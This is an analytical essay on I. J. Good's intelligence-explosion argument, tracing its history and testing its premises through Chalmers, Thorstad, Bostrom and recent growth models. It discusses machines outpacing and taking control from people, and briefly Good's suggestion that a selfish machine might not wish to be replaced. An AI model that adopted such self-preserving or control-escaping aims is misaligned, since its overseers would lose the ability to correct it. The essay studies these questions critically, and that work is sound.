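# The intelligence explosion since I. J. Good, and whether a machine that understands its own design is a point of no return

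## What did I. J. Good mean by an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Building clever machines is intellectual work, so a machine that does such work well enough could build a better machine, which could build a better one again. The British statistician Irving John Good (1916–2009) published this argument in 1959 and gave it its name and best-known form in 1965. For decades it interested mainly philosophers, novelists and a few computer scientists. AI companies and economists are now trying to settle it with data, because AI systems have begun to do much of the work of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concludes from preliminary evidence that an explosion is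 possible. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Good studied mathematics at Cambridge and worked as a statistician alongside Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, during the Second World War. He described the intelligence explosion several times, and the differences between his versions matter for judging the argument.

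### From the IBM lecture to the 1965 paper

Good, then with the Royal Naval Scientific Service, lectured at an IBM research laboratory in New York State on 17 December 1958. IBM printed the text the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). It deals mostly with the brain and with the perceptron, a learning machine, made of simple artificial neurons, that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was developing. The intelligence explosion takes up a few sentences on the last page.

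Good wrote that once people have a machine that is "good enough", at a cost of perhaps 100 million dollars, they can use it to design an even better one. At this point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He predicted that people would then hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. The result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and Good thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

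He did not say what the machine had to be good enough for, but the natural reading is that it had to be good enough at design and could be worse than people at many other things. He also had a second reason to expect a sudden change, which does not depend on machines designing machines. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it came near a "critical size", so there would be only a short time between having no very good machine and having a great many. Good valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers partly because they would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt.

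He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would arrive in 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which from the date of the lecture means roughly 1972 to 1989. This assumed that one would arrive within a century, which he thought more likely than not. His reason for doubt was the number of neurons in the human cortex, about five billion on the estimate he used. His reasons for expecting success were that electronic parts might within ten years run a million times as fast as neurons, and that engineers can select intelligently while evolution selects blindly.

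Good (1962) gave a more detailed version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, meaning its capacity before any education. For many times the expense, one could then probably match a human baby, and for a small percentage more, "the baby Newton and better". People would educate this machine, "teach it its own construction" and ask it for a far more economical and larger design. An explosive development in science would "unquestionably" follow, and a note defines explosive as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". The same note refers to the IBM lecture and to a page in the 1951 volume of the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, so the idea may be older than the lecture.

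In the 1962 essay, Good is also at his most open about how the forecast could fail. He wrote that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. Machines would then search libraries, translate and write uninspired poetry at great speed, and the hope of an explosion would rest on specially bred human geniuses. Good thought it more likely than not that no such ceiling exists, and he gave 1978 as the date for his forecast.

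*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. According to a footnote reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, the paper grew out of talks given in October 1962 and January 1963, and Good finished the text in May 1964. Most of the fifty-odd pages that follow the opening claim concern meaning, memory and "cell assemblies", groups of neurons that act together. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He thought ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to guess on what principles.

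Good's argument is one short paragraph. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine "could design even better machines". There would "then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concludes that the first such machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

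Good sounded about equally confident in all three texts, writing "clearly" in 1959 and "unquestionably" in 1962 and 1965, but he raised the threshold considerably. In 1959 the machine only had to be good enough, while in 1965 it had to be far better than everyone at all intellectual work. The stricter definition makes the step to machine design look automatic, since designing machines is itself intellectual work. But it excludes a machine that designs brilliantly and is mediocre at the rest, even though such a machine might set off the same loop. Good also changed what he expected to explode, from science in 1962 to intelligence in 1965.

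Good also made a new forecast, that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge included this forecast alongside Good's argument in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*. Nobody built such a machine by the end of the century, and all of Good's dates were too early. That is a reason to distrust his sense of how hard the first machine would be to build, but it is little evidence about what would happen after somebody had built it.

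### The premises

Good packed several claims into very few words. Written out, with the unstated ones included, the argument runs:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every person in all intellectual activities.
2. The design of machines is one of those activities.
3. A machine that surpasses every human designer can design a machine better than itself.
4. Somebody, or the machine, will put this ability to use, and each new machine will repeat the step.
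5. The gains will come fast enough, and continue for long enough, to leave human intelligence far behind.

The conclusion is that an intelligence explosion will occur. Premise 1 is the forecast that such a machine will come. Without that premise, the rest of the argument still supports a conditional claim that if such a machine comes, an explosion follows. Premise 2 appears almost word for word in Good's text.

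In premise 3, "even better machines" is ambiguous. It could mean better than the machines people design, and that much follows from premises 1 and 2. Or it could mean better than the ultraintelligent machine itself, which a loop requires. Good's 1959 wording, in which a machine designs "an even better machine", suggests the second reading.

Good (1965) does not state premises 4 and 5 separately but implies both with the words "then unquestionably". The philosopher Toby Ord makes premise 4 explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He notes that Good's argument implicitly repeats the design step, so that a first AI creates a second, the second a third, and so on, each more capable than the last at intellectual work, including AI research. Economists have examined premise 5. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes Good's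 "unquestionably" as an example of the common mistake of treating fully automated research as sufficient to keep progress accelerating. In its models, the explosion may fail to happen if new ideas get harder to find, or if the loop runs short of some input that the machines cannot supply.

### Forerunners

Several people had parts of this idea before Good. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler published a newspaper letter titled "Darwin among the Machines". He described machines as a new form of life that evolves much faster than animals and will eventually rule over people. But in his account people improve the machines, breeding their own successors as they breed cattle.

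Turing came nearer to Good's idea in 1951. He described how a computer might learn and improve its abilities, and concluded that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He therefore thought we should expect the machines to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, lists this as an early statement of a possibly rapid machine takeover. In another passage from the same year, which Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing allowed that people might keep the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, but thought that the species would still feel greatly humbled. These passages cover machines overtaking people and the possible loss of control, but they do not describe a machine designing its successor.

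That element appears in 1952, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch reported a proposal by the mathematician John von Neumann. Experience with simple machines suggests that a machine can only make things simpler than itself. Von Neumann argued that this limit disappears above a certain complexity, where a suitable machine could collect parts from its surroundings, assemble them into a copy of itself and copy its program into the new machine. McCulloch added that such a machine, being able to learn, could make other machines better adapted to their environment. This is close to premise 3, but a better-adapted machine is not necessarily more intelligent, and McCulloch did not claim that the process would speed up.

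The last forerunner, John von Neumann, was concerned with speed. In 1958, the year after von Neumann's death, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge remarks in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that von Neumann still seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind rather than a superhuman intellect. On this record, Good's contribution was to connect the forerunners' ideas by arguing that machines would overtake people, and do so quickly, because they would design other machines.

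### What a present-day AI system consists of

When Good wrote about designing a better machine, he meant a physical object that someone would have to pay for and assemble. For today's systems, "design" covers several different things, and the 1959 lecture contains a useful starting point for explaining them.

In Rosenblatt's perceptron, as Good described it, each inner unit receives signals over positive and negative connections. If *x* of its positive connections and *y* of its negative ones are active, its output is (*x* − *y*)*v*, where *v* is a number specific to that unit. Reinforcing a unit means raising its *v*. The experimenter shows the machine a shape, reinforces the units that contributed to a correct response, and repeats. Nobody writes a rule for telling squares from circles, so if the machine learns to do it, the ability lies in the values of *v*.

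Modern neural networks are far larger and learn by better methods, but the principle is the same. Their adjustable numbers, often many billions, are called weights. Program code specifies how the network combines the weights with its input. The training process consists of data, a measure of success and a procedure for adjusting the weights little by little until the network does well. Engineers write the code and choose the training process, but they do not write the weights themselves. Working out from the weights why a system behaves as it does is a research problem.

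On its own, a trained network only takes an input and returns an output. To run experiments or write a large program, it needs surrounding software that passes it files, executes the commands it produces, returns the results and lets it continue. People call a network with this software an agent. The system's design consists of its code, training process, weights and surrounding software, and changing any of them can improve the system.

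Compute, the amount of computation available, is the other ingredient. Developers need it to train a system, to run it and to test research ideas. A better design can partly replace compute, which researchers track as algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by the training time a network needs to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

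Good's loop could run faster through software than through hardware. Chan and colleagues separate hardware advances, which give more or better chips, from software advances, which improve data, algorithms, code and research processes. Hardware advances depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. A software advance can go straight back into the research that produced it, on existing chips. A large training run can still take three months or more, though developers can also keep improving a system they have already trained. Good's machine designers would have had to wait for factories to build new hardware, while most current work concerns the faster software loop.

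### Recursive self-improvement, and what counts as an explosion

The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. Cunningham and colleagues credit the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularizing the term, and perhaps with coining it, in work from 2001 onwards that extended Good's argument. They also complain that people use it inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include most technologies in history, and others only to one that has fully automated its own improvement.

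Ord deliberately uses the term broadly. It covers research in which people still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, systems that edit their own files or build entirely new systems, and loops that soon stop producing gains. Good had already considered the distinction between improving oneself and building a successor. He wrote in 1962 that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one, and that the remedy was to let it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

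In the wide sense, recursive self-improvement is already under way. Ord's examples include AI that found better procedures for training neural networks in 2016 and AI that found a faster way to multiply matrices in 2022. The term therefore cannot be a synonym for an intelligence explosion, which is one thing that recursive self-improvement might lead to. Current authors do not agree on what would qualify as an explosion.

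Older definitions stay close to Good's. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes an explosion to ever-greater levels of intelligence as each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define it by its endpoint, as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Chan and colleagues instead define it by its pace, as a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, in which advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. The acceleration may come through hardware, software or both.

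In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) defines a software-driven intelligence explosion more narrowly, as one in which the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating progress with no growth in compute or in the number of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues use almost the same condition but call it self-sustaining acceleration. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for a more extreme case, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

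These definitions differ enough to produce purely verbal disagreements. Suppose AI systems make five years of progress in five months, with a fixed stock of chips and no new staff, and then stall for lack of data. Chan and colleagues would call this an intelligence explosion, and so would Tadepalli while it lasted. Cunningham and colleagues would call it a period of self-sustaining acceleration, but not an explosion. Or suppose that capability grows faster than any exponential curve and never stops, yet is finite on every date. Ord shows that such growth is mathematically possible. It would leave human intelligence far behind, as Good described, but it would not meet the definition that requires capability to become infinite in a finite time.

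Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual belief is that the model stops matching reality some time before the date when it reaches infinity. A definition based on infinity therefore classifies equations, which is useful to a theorist, but a policymaker or historian would want one that classifies events. Good's own 1962 description, far faster than ever before in any science, is of the second kind, and the most similar current definition is the one by Chan and colleagues.

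Recent models may still not measure what Good described. Many of them track the efficiency of AI systems, meaning how much research labour a given stock of chips can supply. A sharp rise in efficiency would produce a vast number of machine researchers, but they need not be any more intelligent than the first one. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and regards it as something like a lower bound, since the machines could also work on becoming more intelligent. Good's paragraph was about the machines' intelligence, which according to Ord nobody has yet properly modelled.

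## Does Good's conclusion follow from his premises?

Good's argument, as printed in 1965, is not valid. He states a definition and one premise, that designing machines is an intellectual activity, and both could hold even if no explosion ever happened. Part of his conclusion follows trivially, because a machine that far surpasses everyone at all intellectual work has, by definition, left human intelligence far behind as soon as it exists. But Good still needs an argument that better and better machines would follow in quick succession. The 1959 version needs that argument even more, because its threshold is lower and it relies entirely on the first machine's successors to overtake human intelligence.

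### A machine against a whole laboratory

Good compares his machine with "any man however clever", that is, with one person at a time. But building an advanced machine takes a large organisation, and a machine can surpass every member of an organisation without surpassing the organisation as a whole. Suppose a laboratory of 1,000 people builds a machine that does every intellectual task far better than the best of them, and that does as much work on a large design project as 200 of them. The machine fits Good's definition, but working alone it has only a fifth of the design capacity that produced it, so it might not manage to design even its own equal.

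Chalmers's 2010 summary of Good's idea does not distinguish between individual humans and humans working together. He writes that a machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than the best one humans can design. For this to work, "humans" has to mean each human at the start of the sentence and all of them working together at the end.

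The laboratory could close the gap by using the machine in its research. Together they can do more than the laboratory could alone, so the next machine should be better. But people would still be involved, and the size of the gain would depend on how much the machine adds. Or the laboratory could run the machine very fast, or run many copies of it. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. He thinks speed and numbers alone might produce something close to superintelligence.

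It is disputed whether copies of a machine add to one another's work as colleagues do. The question came up in the comments on *rebooting the singularity*, a forum post in which a philosophical author, posting as cdkg, presents a paper written with Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought. A commenter objected that human researchers bring different ideas and training to a problem, while copies are identical. The reply was that copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people draws on a fixed pool of talent and gets weaker recruits as it grows. The commenter accepted that a few copies might add up, but expected diminishing returns after that, because a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would share all of that engineer's blind spots and become "a literal groupthink factory". Both effects seem plausible, and neither side had measurements.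 Copies also need compute, and if one machine occupies most of the available chips, there are not enough left to run a thousand copies. Good's argument therefore needs the extra premise that the machines, in the numbers somebody can afford to run, can design better machines than the whole organisation that built them.

### How much better, and how soon?

Even if that premise is true, the explosion does not follow. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine is at level 100 on some scale of intelligence and designs one at level 110, and each later gain is half the one before. The levels are then 100, 110, 115, 117.5, 118.75 and so on. After *n* redesigns the level is 120 − 20/2ⁿ, which approaches 120 but never reaches it. Every machine designs a better one, as Good says, but the total gain always stays below 20 per cent. The computer scientist Toby Walsh writes more generally, in a passage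 quoted in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), that a system might improve itself infinitely often while the overall change in its intelligence stays bounded.

Shrinking gains do not always lead to a ceiling. If the gains are 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and so on (10 divided by the generation number), the level eventually passes any figure. But it takes more than 12,000 generations to get from 100 to 200, so unlimited growth can still be too slow to notice.

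Steady percentage gains can be slow as well. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. The balance grows exponentially, but it takes about 70 years to double, and its owner never experiences a "wealth explosion". The speed of a loop also depends on what Ord calls the generation time, the time one trip round the loop takes. Machines that improve by 10% per generation will have doubled after eight generations. That is eight months if a generation takes a month, and eighty years if it takes a decade.

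All these examples assume a scale, and the choice of scale can make an explosion appear or disappear. Walsh points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if intelligence is measured logarithmically. Changing the scale can also make the converging series look explosive. If each machine's score is replaced by 2,000 divided by its distance from 120, the same machines score 100, 200, 400 and 800, although they are no more capable than before. A series of numbers is evidence of an explosion only if the scale measures something that matters about what the machines can do.

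Chalmers tests the form of Good's argument with a parody, prompted by a teacher in a Berkeley audience who remarked that what is true of designing machines may also be true of teaching people. A superteacher is a teacher, trained by us, who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone will accept this conclusion, although the argument follows Good's almost word for word. Chalmers thinks the parody fails because it is unclear whether we could train a superteacher at all, and because a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, since the capacity of the pupils' brains sets a limit. AI design may well differ from teaching in both respects, but Good's argument would then depend on a fact about AI design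 that his paragraph does not state.

### A chain of equal steps

Chalmers repaired the argument in 2010 by giving each step a fixed minimum size. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that if there is AI there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will be AI++. He allows centuries for the arrival of AI and decades for each later step. He adds the proviso "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

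Chalmers gives two arguments for expecting AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers who can simulate it closely enough will have built an AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. Getting from AI to AI+ then depends on how the AI was built. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Simulating brains is not obviously extendible, because beyond a certain point a more exact simulation is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

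The amplification from AI+ to AI++ is Good's loop. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is defined as one that AIₙ created and that exceeds AIₙ by at least δ. The central premise is that whenever there is an AIₙ, there will, absent defeaters, be an AIₙ₊₁. It follows by mathematical induction that a long enough series of these steps reaches AI++.

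Chalmers treats δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times, so enough steps of size δ will cover the difference between a genius and AI++. If each machine is 1.1 times as intelligent as its creator, 49 steps are enough. These would fit into three decades if each took about seven months, and Chalmers expects the steps to be quick because the machines would run on much faster hardware than brains. The argument therefore needs only a finite number of large enough steps, and improvement could stop after that.

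The steps do not shrink if increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. On this assumption, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator can design a machine at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best its creator could design. Chalmers considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument. He notes that it needs to hold only for some type of system that people can build, and only over the required number of steps.

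Chalmers treats AI₀ as a single system with a level of intelligence. If AI₀ is really an organisation, such as a laboratory, the first machine to surpass every individual may be less capable than its creator, in which case δ is negative and the chain never starts. Chalmers could instead let AI₁ be a later machine that surpasses the organisation, but he would then have to show that such a machine will be built, since its existence no longer follows from the definition of AI+.

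The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to the chain itself. Chalmers quotes him as saying that the argument is unsound because a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit", as the series that stalls below 120 does. Chalmers answered that McDermott had overlooked the definitions, which require every step to be at least δ. In the example, the creator is at level 90 and the first machine is at 100, so δ is 10 points. The machine at 110 counts as AI₂, but the machine at 115 does not count as AI₃ because it is only 5 points better than its creator. The converging series therefore describes a world in which Chalmers's central premise is false, and does not show that his argument is invalid.

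I think Chalmers was right on the formal point, but McDermott had identified the right part of the argument to question.

 

Chalmers concedes that he has no conclusive argument that AI++ is possible, and that the prospects for an explosion may depend largely on the proportionality thesis. McDermott also objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that a small extension is enough to get from AI to AI+, and that he expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods after that.

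### Where the chain could break

Chalmers sorts the ways an explosion could fail into three kinds. One kind, structural obstacles, would mean that no ability amplifies itself in the required way. Human intelligence might already be near the upper limit, people might be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns might diminish, with a 10 per cent gain leading to one of 5 per cent and then 2.5 per cent. He finds it unlikely that evolution happened to stop close to the upper limit, and he takes diminishing returns most seriously. He answers that small differences between designers seem to produce large differences between designs. His example is Alan Turing, whose abilities led to the computer, while an average person's would have led to nothing important. He adds that designers aren't limited to small improvements, since they can also recognise a promising design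 that is quite different from the current one and move directly to it.

Correlation obstacles arise if the ability that grows does not bring with it the abilities people care about. For example, machines might become ever better at programming but not at science or at making peace. Chalmers thinks it is an open question whether this would happen, but he suspects that enough abilities would grow together to make an explosion interesting. He also offers a version of the argument that does not assume a single scale of intelligence.

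Some manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, are situational, such as wars, accidents and shortages of resources. Others are motivational: people may decide not to build AI+, governments may prevent it, or the machines may not want to create successors. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++, absent defeaters. That proviso makes his conclusion safer but less informative. Suppose that machine designers could improve themselves a hundredfold but run out of chips after the second generation. Chalmers counts resource limits as defeaters, though he admits that the line between lacking resources and lacking the capacity is blurry. His conclusion could then be true even if AI++ never arrives. Someone who wants a forecast has to estimate how likely the defeaters are.

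### Is there reason to expect steady gains?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes only the assumption that growth would be fast and sustained. The hypothesis he criticizes is that the intelligence of self-improving machines will accelerate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. He argues that such a strong claim starts with a low probability, so its defenders need very good evidence, and showing that it is possible is not enough.

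The burden of proof depends on the claim and on what one compares it with. It is heavy for the claim that growth will continue until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, and lighter for the event that Chan and colleagues define, in which years of progress happen within months. Anyone who reads economic history as a series of accelerations over thousands of years will also find another acceleration less surprising than Thorstad does.

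Thorstad also gives positive reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad stresses that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so machine researchers would face it too. He is right, but progress can still speed up if research effort grows faster than the difficulty, and machine researchers are a new source of effort. The central question in the formal growth models is whether effort or difficulty grows faster.

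Thorstad also cites bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the remaining tenth cannot, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. This is a serious objection to growth over many orders of magnitude, but a tenfold speed-up would be enough for an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. Thorstad also appeals to physical limits, such as transistors only about ten atoms across. These limits rule out growth for ever, which Chalmers's finite chain does not require.

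His last reason is that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential increases in compute brought only linear gains. Walsh's warning about scales applies here. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. The chess and Go figures are therefore weaker evidence than they look, though this objection does not apply to the weather prediction results.

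Thorstad is most persuasive when he examines the evidence for the opposing view. He points out that Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it cannot show that gains would stay proportionate over dozens of generations. In using the example, Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. And as far as anyone knows, Turing's machines could not design anything, so the example does not include even one case of a machine designing a better one.

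The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for sustained growth in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his model, a system's intelligence *I* rises at a rate equal to optimisation power (the design effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence). If effort grows in proportion to *I* and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also falls in proportion to 1/*I*, the rate of growth is proportional to *I*², and intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. With Bostrom's figures, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

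Thorstad finds little support for low recalcitrance. Bostrom suggests that developers could simplify a simulated brain, give a system more to read or run it on better hardware. Thorstad accepts that these would help, but sees no reason why they would help enough, for long enough. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be all that is missing, or that a system might cross a threshold of general reasoning. To Thorstad, these suggestions seem to restate the hope that recalcitrance is low without supporting it.

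Bostrom uses history to argue for falling recalcitrance. If systems double in capacity every 18 months under constant effort, then each added unit must be getting easier. Thorstad replies that effort was not constant and that transistors are not intelligence. The first objection is weaker than he suggests. Bostrom defines recalcitrance per unit, and even at eighteen times the effort per doubling, each transistor takes far less effort to add, because a late doubling adds vastly more transistors than an early one. The second objection is stronger, because we can infer little from the history of hardware about how hard it is to add intelligence unless intelligence rose roughly in step with hardware.

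*Rebooting the Singularity* is the most direct recent reply to such criticism. It separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is much better supported and nearly as worrying for AI safety. For the strong version, it offers data on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of the conditions for rapid growth. The division is sensible because Thorstad's objections are strongest against growth over many orders of magnitude, and much weaker against a burst of progress that changes the world and then slows down.

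### The argument in a valid form

Good's argument is valid once its missing premises are added. Let δ be a ratio greater than 1 and *k* a number of generations.

1. People will build machines that, in the numbers they can afford to run, out-design the whole organisation that built them.
2. Each of the next *k* generations can design a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself.
3. The product of these gains, δᵏ, is large enough to count as leaving human intelligence far behind.
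4. All *k* generations together take months or a few years.
5. Somebody, or the machines themselves, will carry out each step, and the compute and other inputs will be available.

An intelligence explosion in Good's sense then follows. The third premise is arithmetic once δ and *k* are known and there is an agreed scale. The others are empirical, and each needs its own evidence. They concern how AI systems compare with entire research teams, whether gains hold up from one generation to the next, how long a generation takes, and what could interrupt the work. For an explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, the gains would have to last only long enough to produce progress that would otherwise have taken several years.

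## Must a machine understand its own design to improve it?

Good's argument, in its valid form, needs each generation of machines to design a better one, but leaves open how much the designers must know about themselves. In his 1962 version, people would teach the first machine its own construction before asking it for an improved design. That sounds like a demand for self-understanding, but the word covers at least four different abilities:

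- holding a complete description of oneself, such as a copy of one's program code and weights;
- predicting one's own behaviour, for instance how one will answer a question one has not yet seen;
- knowing why the design works, which means knowing which features produce which abilities and what would happen if they were different;
- proving that a change to the design is an improvement.

A system can have one of these without the others. A language model with access to the file that stores its weights has a complete description of its network, yet it may be unable to say what any single weight does.

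### Good on learning and understanding

In the 1959 lecture, Good defined learning for any organisation that has an aim and a procedure for pursuing it. The organisation learns if it uses experience to modify the procedure in a way that tends to improve it. Its method of making these modifications is also a procedure, which he called type II. Type II learning takes place when experience tends to improve that method too, and so on for higher types. A chess program that values its knights more highly after a series of defeats is learning. If it also finds that small adjustments work better than large ones, and makes smaller ones from then on, that is type II learning.

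Type II learning is close to what people now call recursive self-improvement, and Good defined it without mentioning understanding. Trial and error qualifies, as long as the results tend to get better.

Good thought that the difference in people between understanding something and merely doing it right is mainly the ability to put it into words. One of the best breaststroke swimmers at his old school was exceptionally intelligent but could not describe how he swam. For automata, Good defined understanding as adequate "symbolizing, or coding, or classification" of a class of stimuli. By this modest standard, a machine would understand its own design if it had good categories for its parts and states, even if it could not explain why they work. Good thought a designer could choose how much weight an automaton gives to understanding, much as a swimming teacher can throw novices into the water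 or begin with hydrodynamics. He recommended a middle course that depends on the student.

He also considered the objection that nobody can imitate intelligence without understanding it. He replied that this is not logically watertight, because it may be possible to copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. A copy is not in itself an improvement, though a copy that runs faster might be. Going further would be harder because, as in Chalmers's doubt about simulated brains, making a copy more exact does not make it more intelligent.

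Good thought an improving machine needs a way to recognise improvement. If it could tell when it had found a better way to classify its experiences, it could reward itself and so improve without any outside response. He knew how to write such a test for data points that fall into clusters, because statisticians can measure how well a method separates the clusters. For other cases, he thought the machine would need some measure of simplicity. He thought people who lack such a measure rely on a feeling of aesthetic pleasure instead.

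### How a machine can contain its own description

Von Neumann showed how a machine can contain a complete description of itself without an infinite regress in his September 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. The regress may seem unavoidable because the description is part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

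Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a reservoir of spare parts. Component A builds whatever an instruction describes, and component B copies any instruction without interpreting it. A control mechanism, C, has A build the machine described in the instruction, then has B copy the instruction, puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it. A, B and C together are called D. If the instruction describes D, the machine builds another D and gives it a copy of the instruction, so the offspring can reproduce in the same way. The instruction doesn't need to contain a description of itself, which would lead to an infinite regress, because the machine copies the instruction separately after following it to build D.

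The instruction can also describe an additional machine F, which each generation builds along with its successor. If an accident alters the part of the instruction about F, the offspring still reproduce but build something other than F. Von Neumann compared this to a non-lethal mutation. With selection, such machines could improve over many generations even though no part of them understands the design.

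The construction is the basis for the complexity threshold that McCulloch reported, above which a machine can make things at least as complex as itself. Von Neumann expected simpler machines to fall short because a machine must contain a description of whatever it builds, as well as the equipment to carry the description out. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes a manuscript in which he wrote that above this threshold the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive".

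The wording is strikingly close to Good's, but von Neumann's construction establishes less than Good's argument needs. Above the threshold, a machine can build a better machine from a better blueprint. But a more complex product requires a longer instruction, and in the lecture somebody has to supply it. The construction doesn't address the design problem of where the better blueprint comes from.

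Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asks whether learning has a similar threshold, a level of ability above which a program can improve itself without limit. He warns that building an equal is not enough to show this, because people might create a machine as intelligent as themselves, and that machine might create another, without either being capable of unlimited improvement. Sceptics call the hope of unlimited improvement the "bootstrap fallacy", because learning programs had stalled for fifty years at a disappointingly low level. Hall thinks the best evidence against this view is the scientific community, which has learned far more than any individual could and shows no sign of reaching a limit. Scientists have also greatly improved their research methods, which is type II learning, while knowing little about how their own brains work. But the community had a growing supply of people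 and instruments, which a machine improving itself in isolation would lack.

The mathematician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem corresponds to von Neumann's result, but for programs. It guarantees that for any computable rule *f* that turns every program into a program, there is a program *e* that computes the same function as *f*(*e*), the program that *f* produces from *e*. If *f* turns each program *x* into "print the text of *x*", then *e* prints its own text. Programmers call such a program a quine, and they write one by using the same text as both a template and the material that fills it.

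If *f* instead turns *x* into "simulate *x* for *T* steps", then *e* simulates its own first *T* steps. The number of steps must be limited because a program that had to simulate its entire run before finishing would also have to simulate the simulation, and would never finish. A program can also predict whether it will answer yes or no to a question and then give the opposite answer, which makes its prediction wrong. No method of self-prediction can therefore work for every program, but this matters little to a designer, who mostly needs to know how a changed version behaves and can find out by running it.

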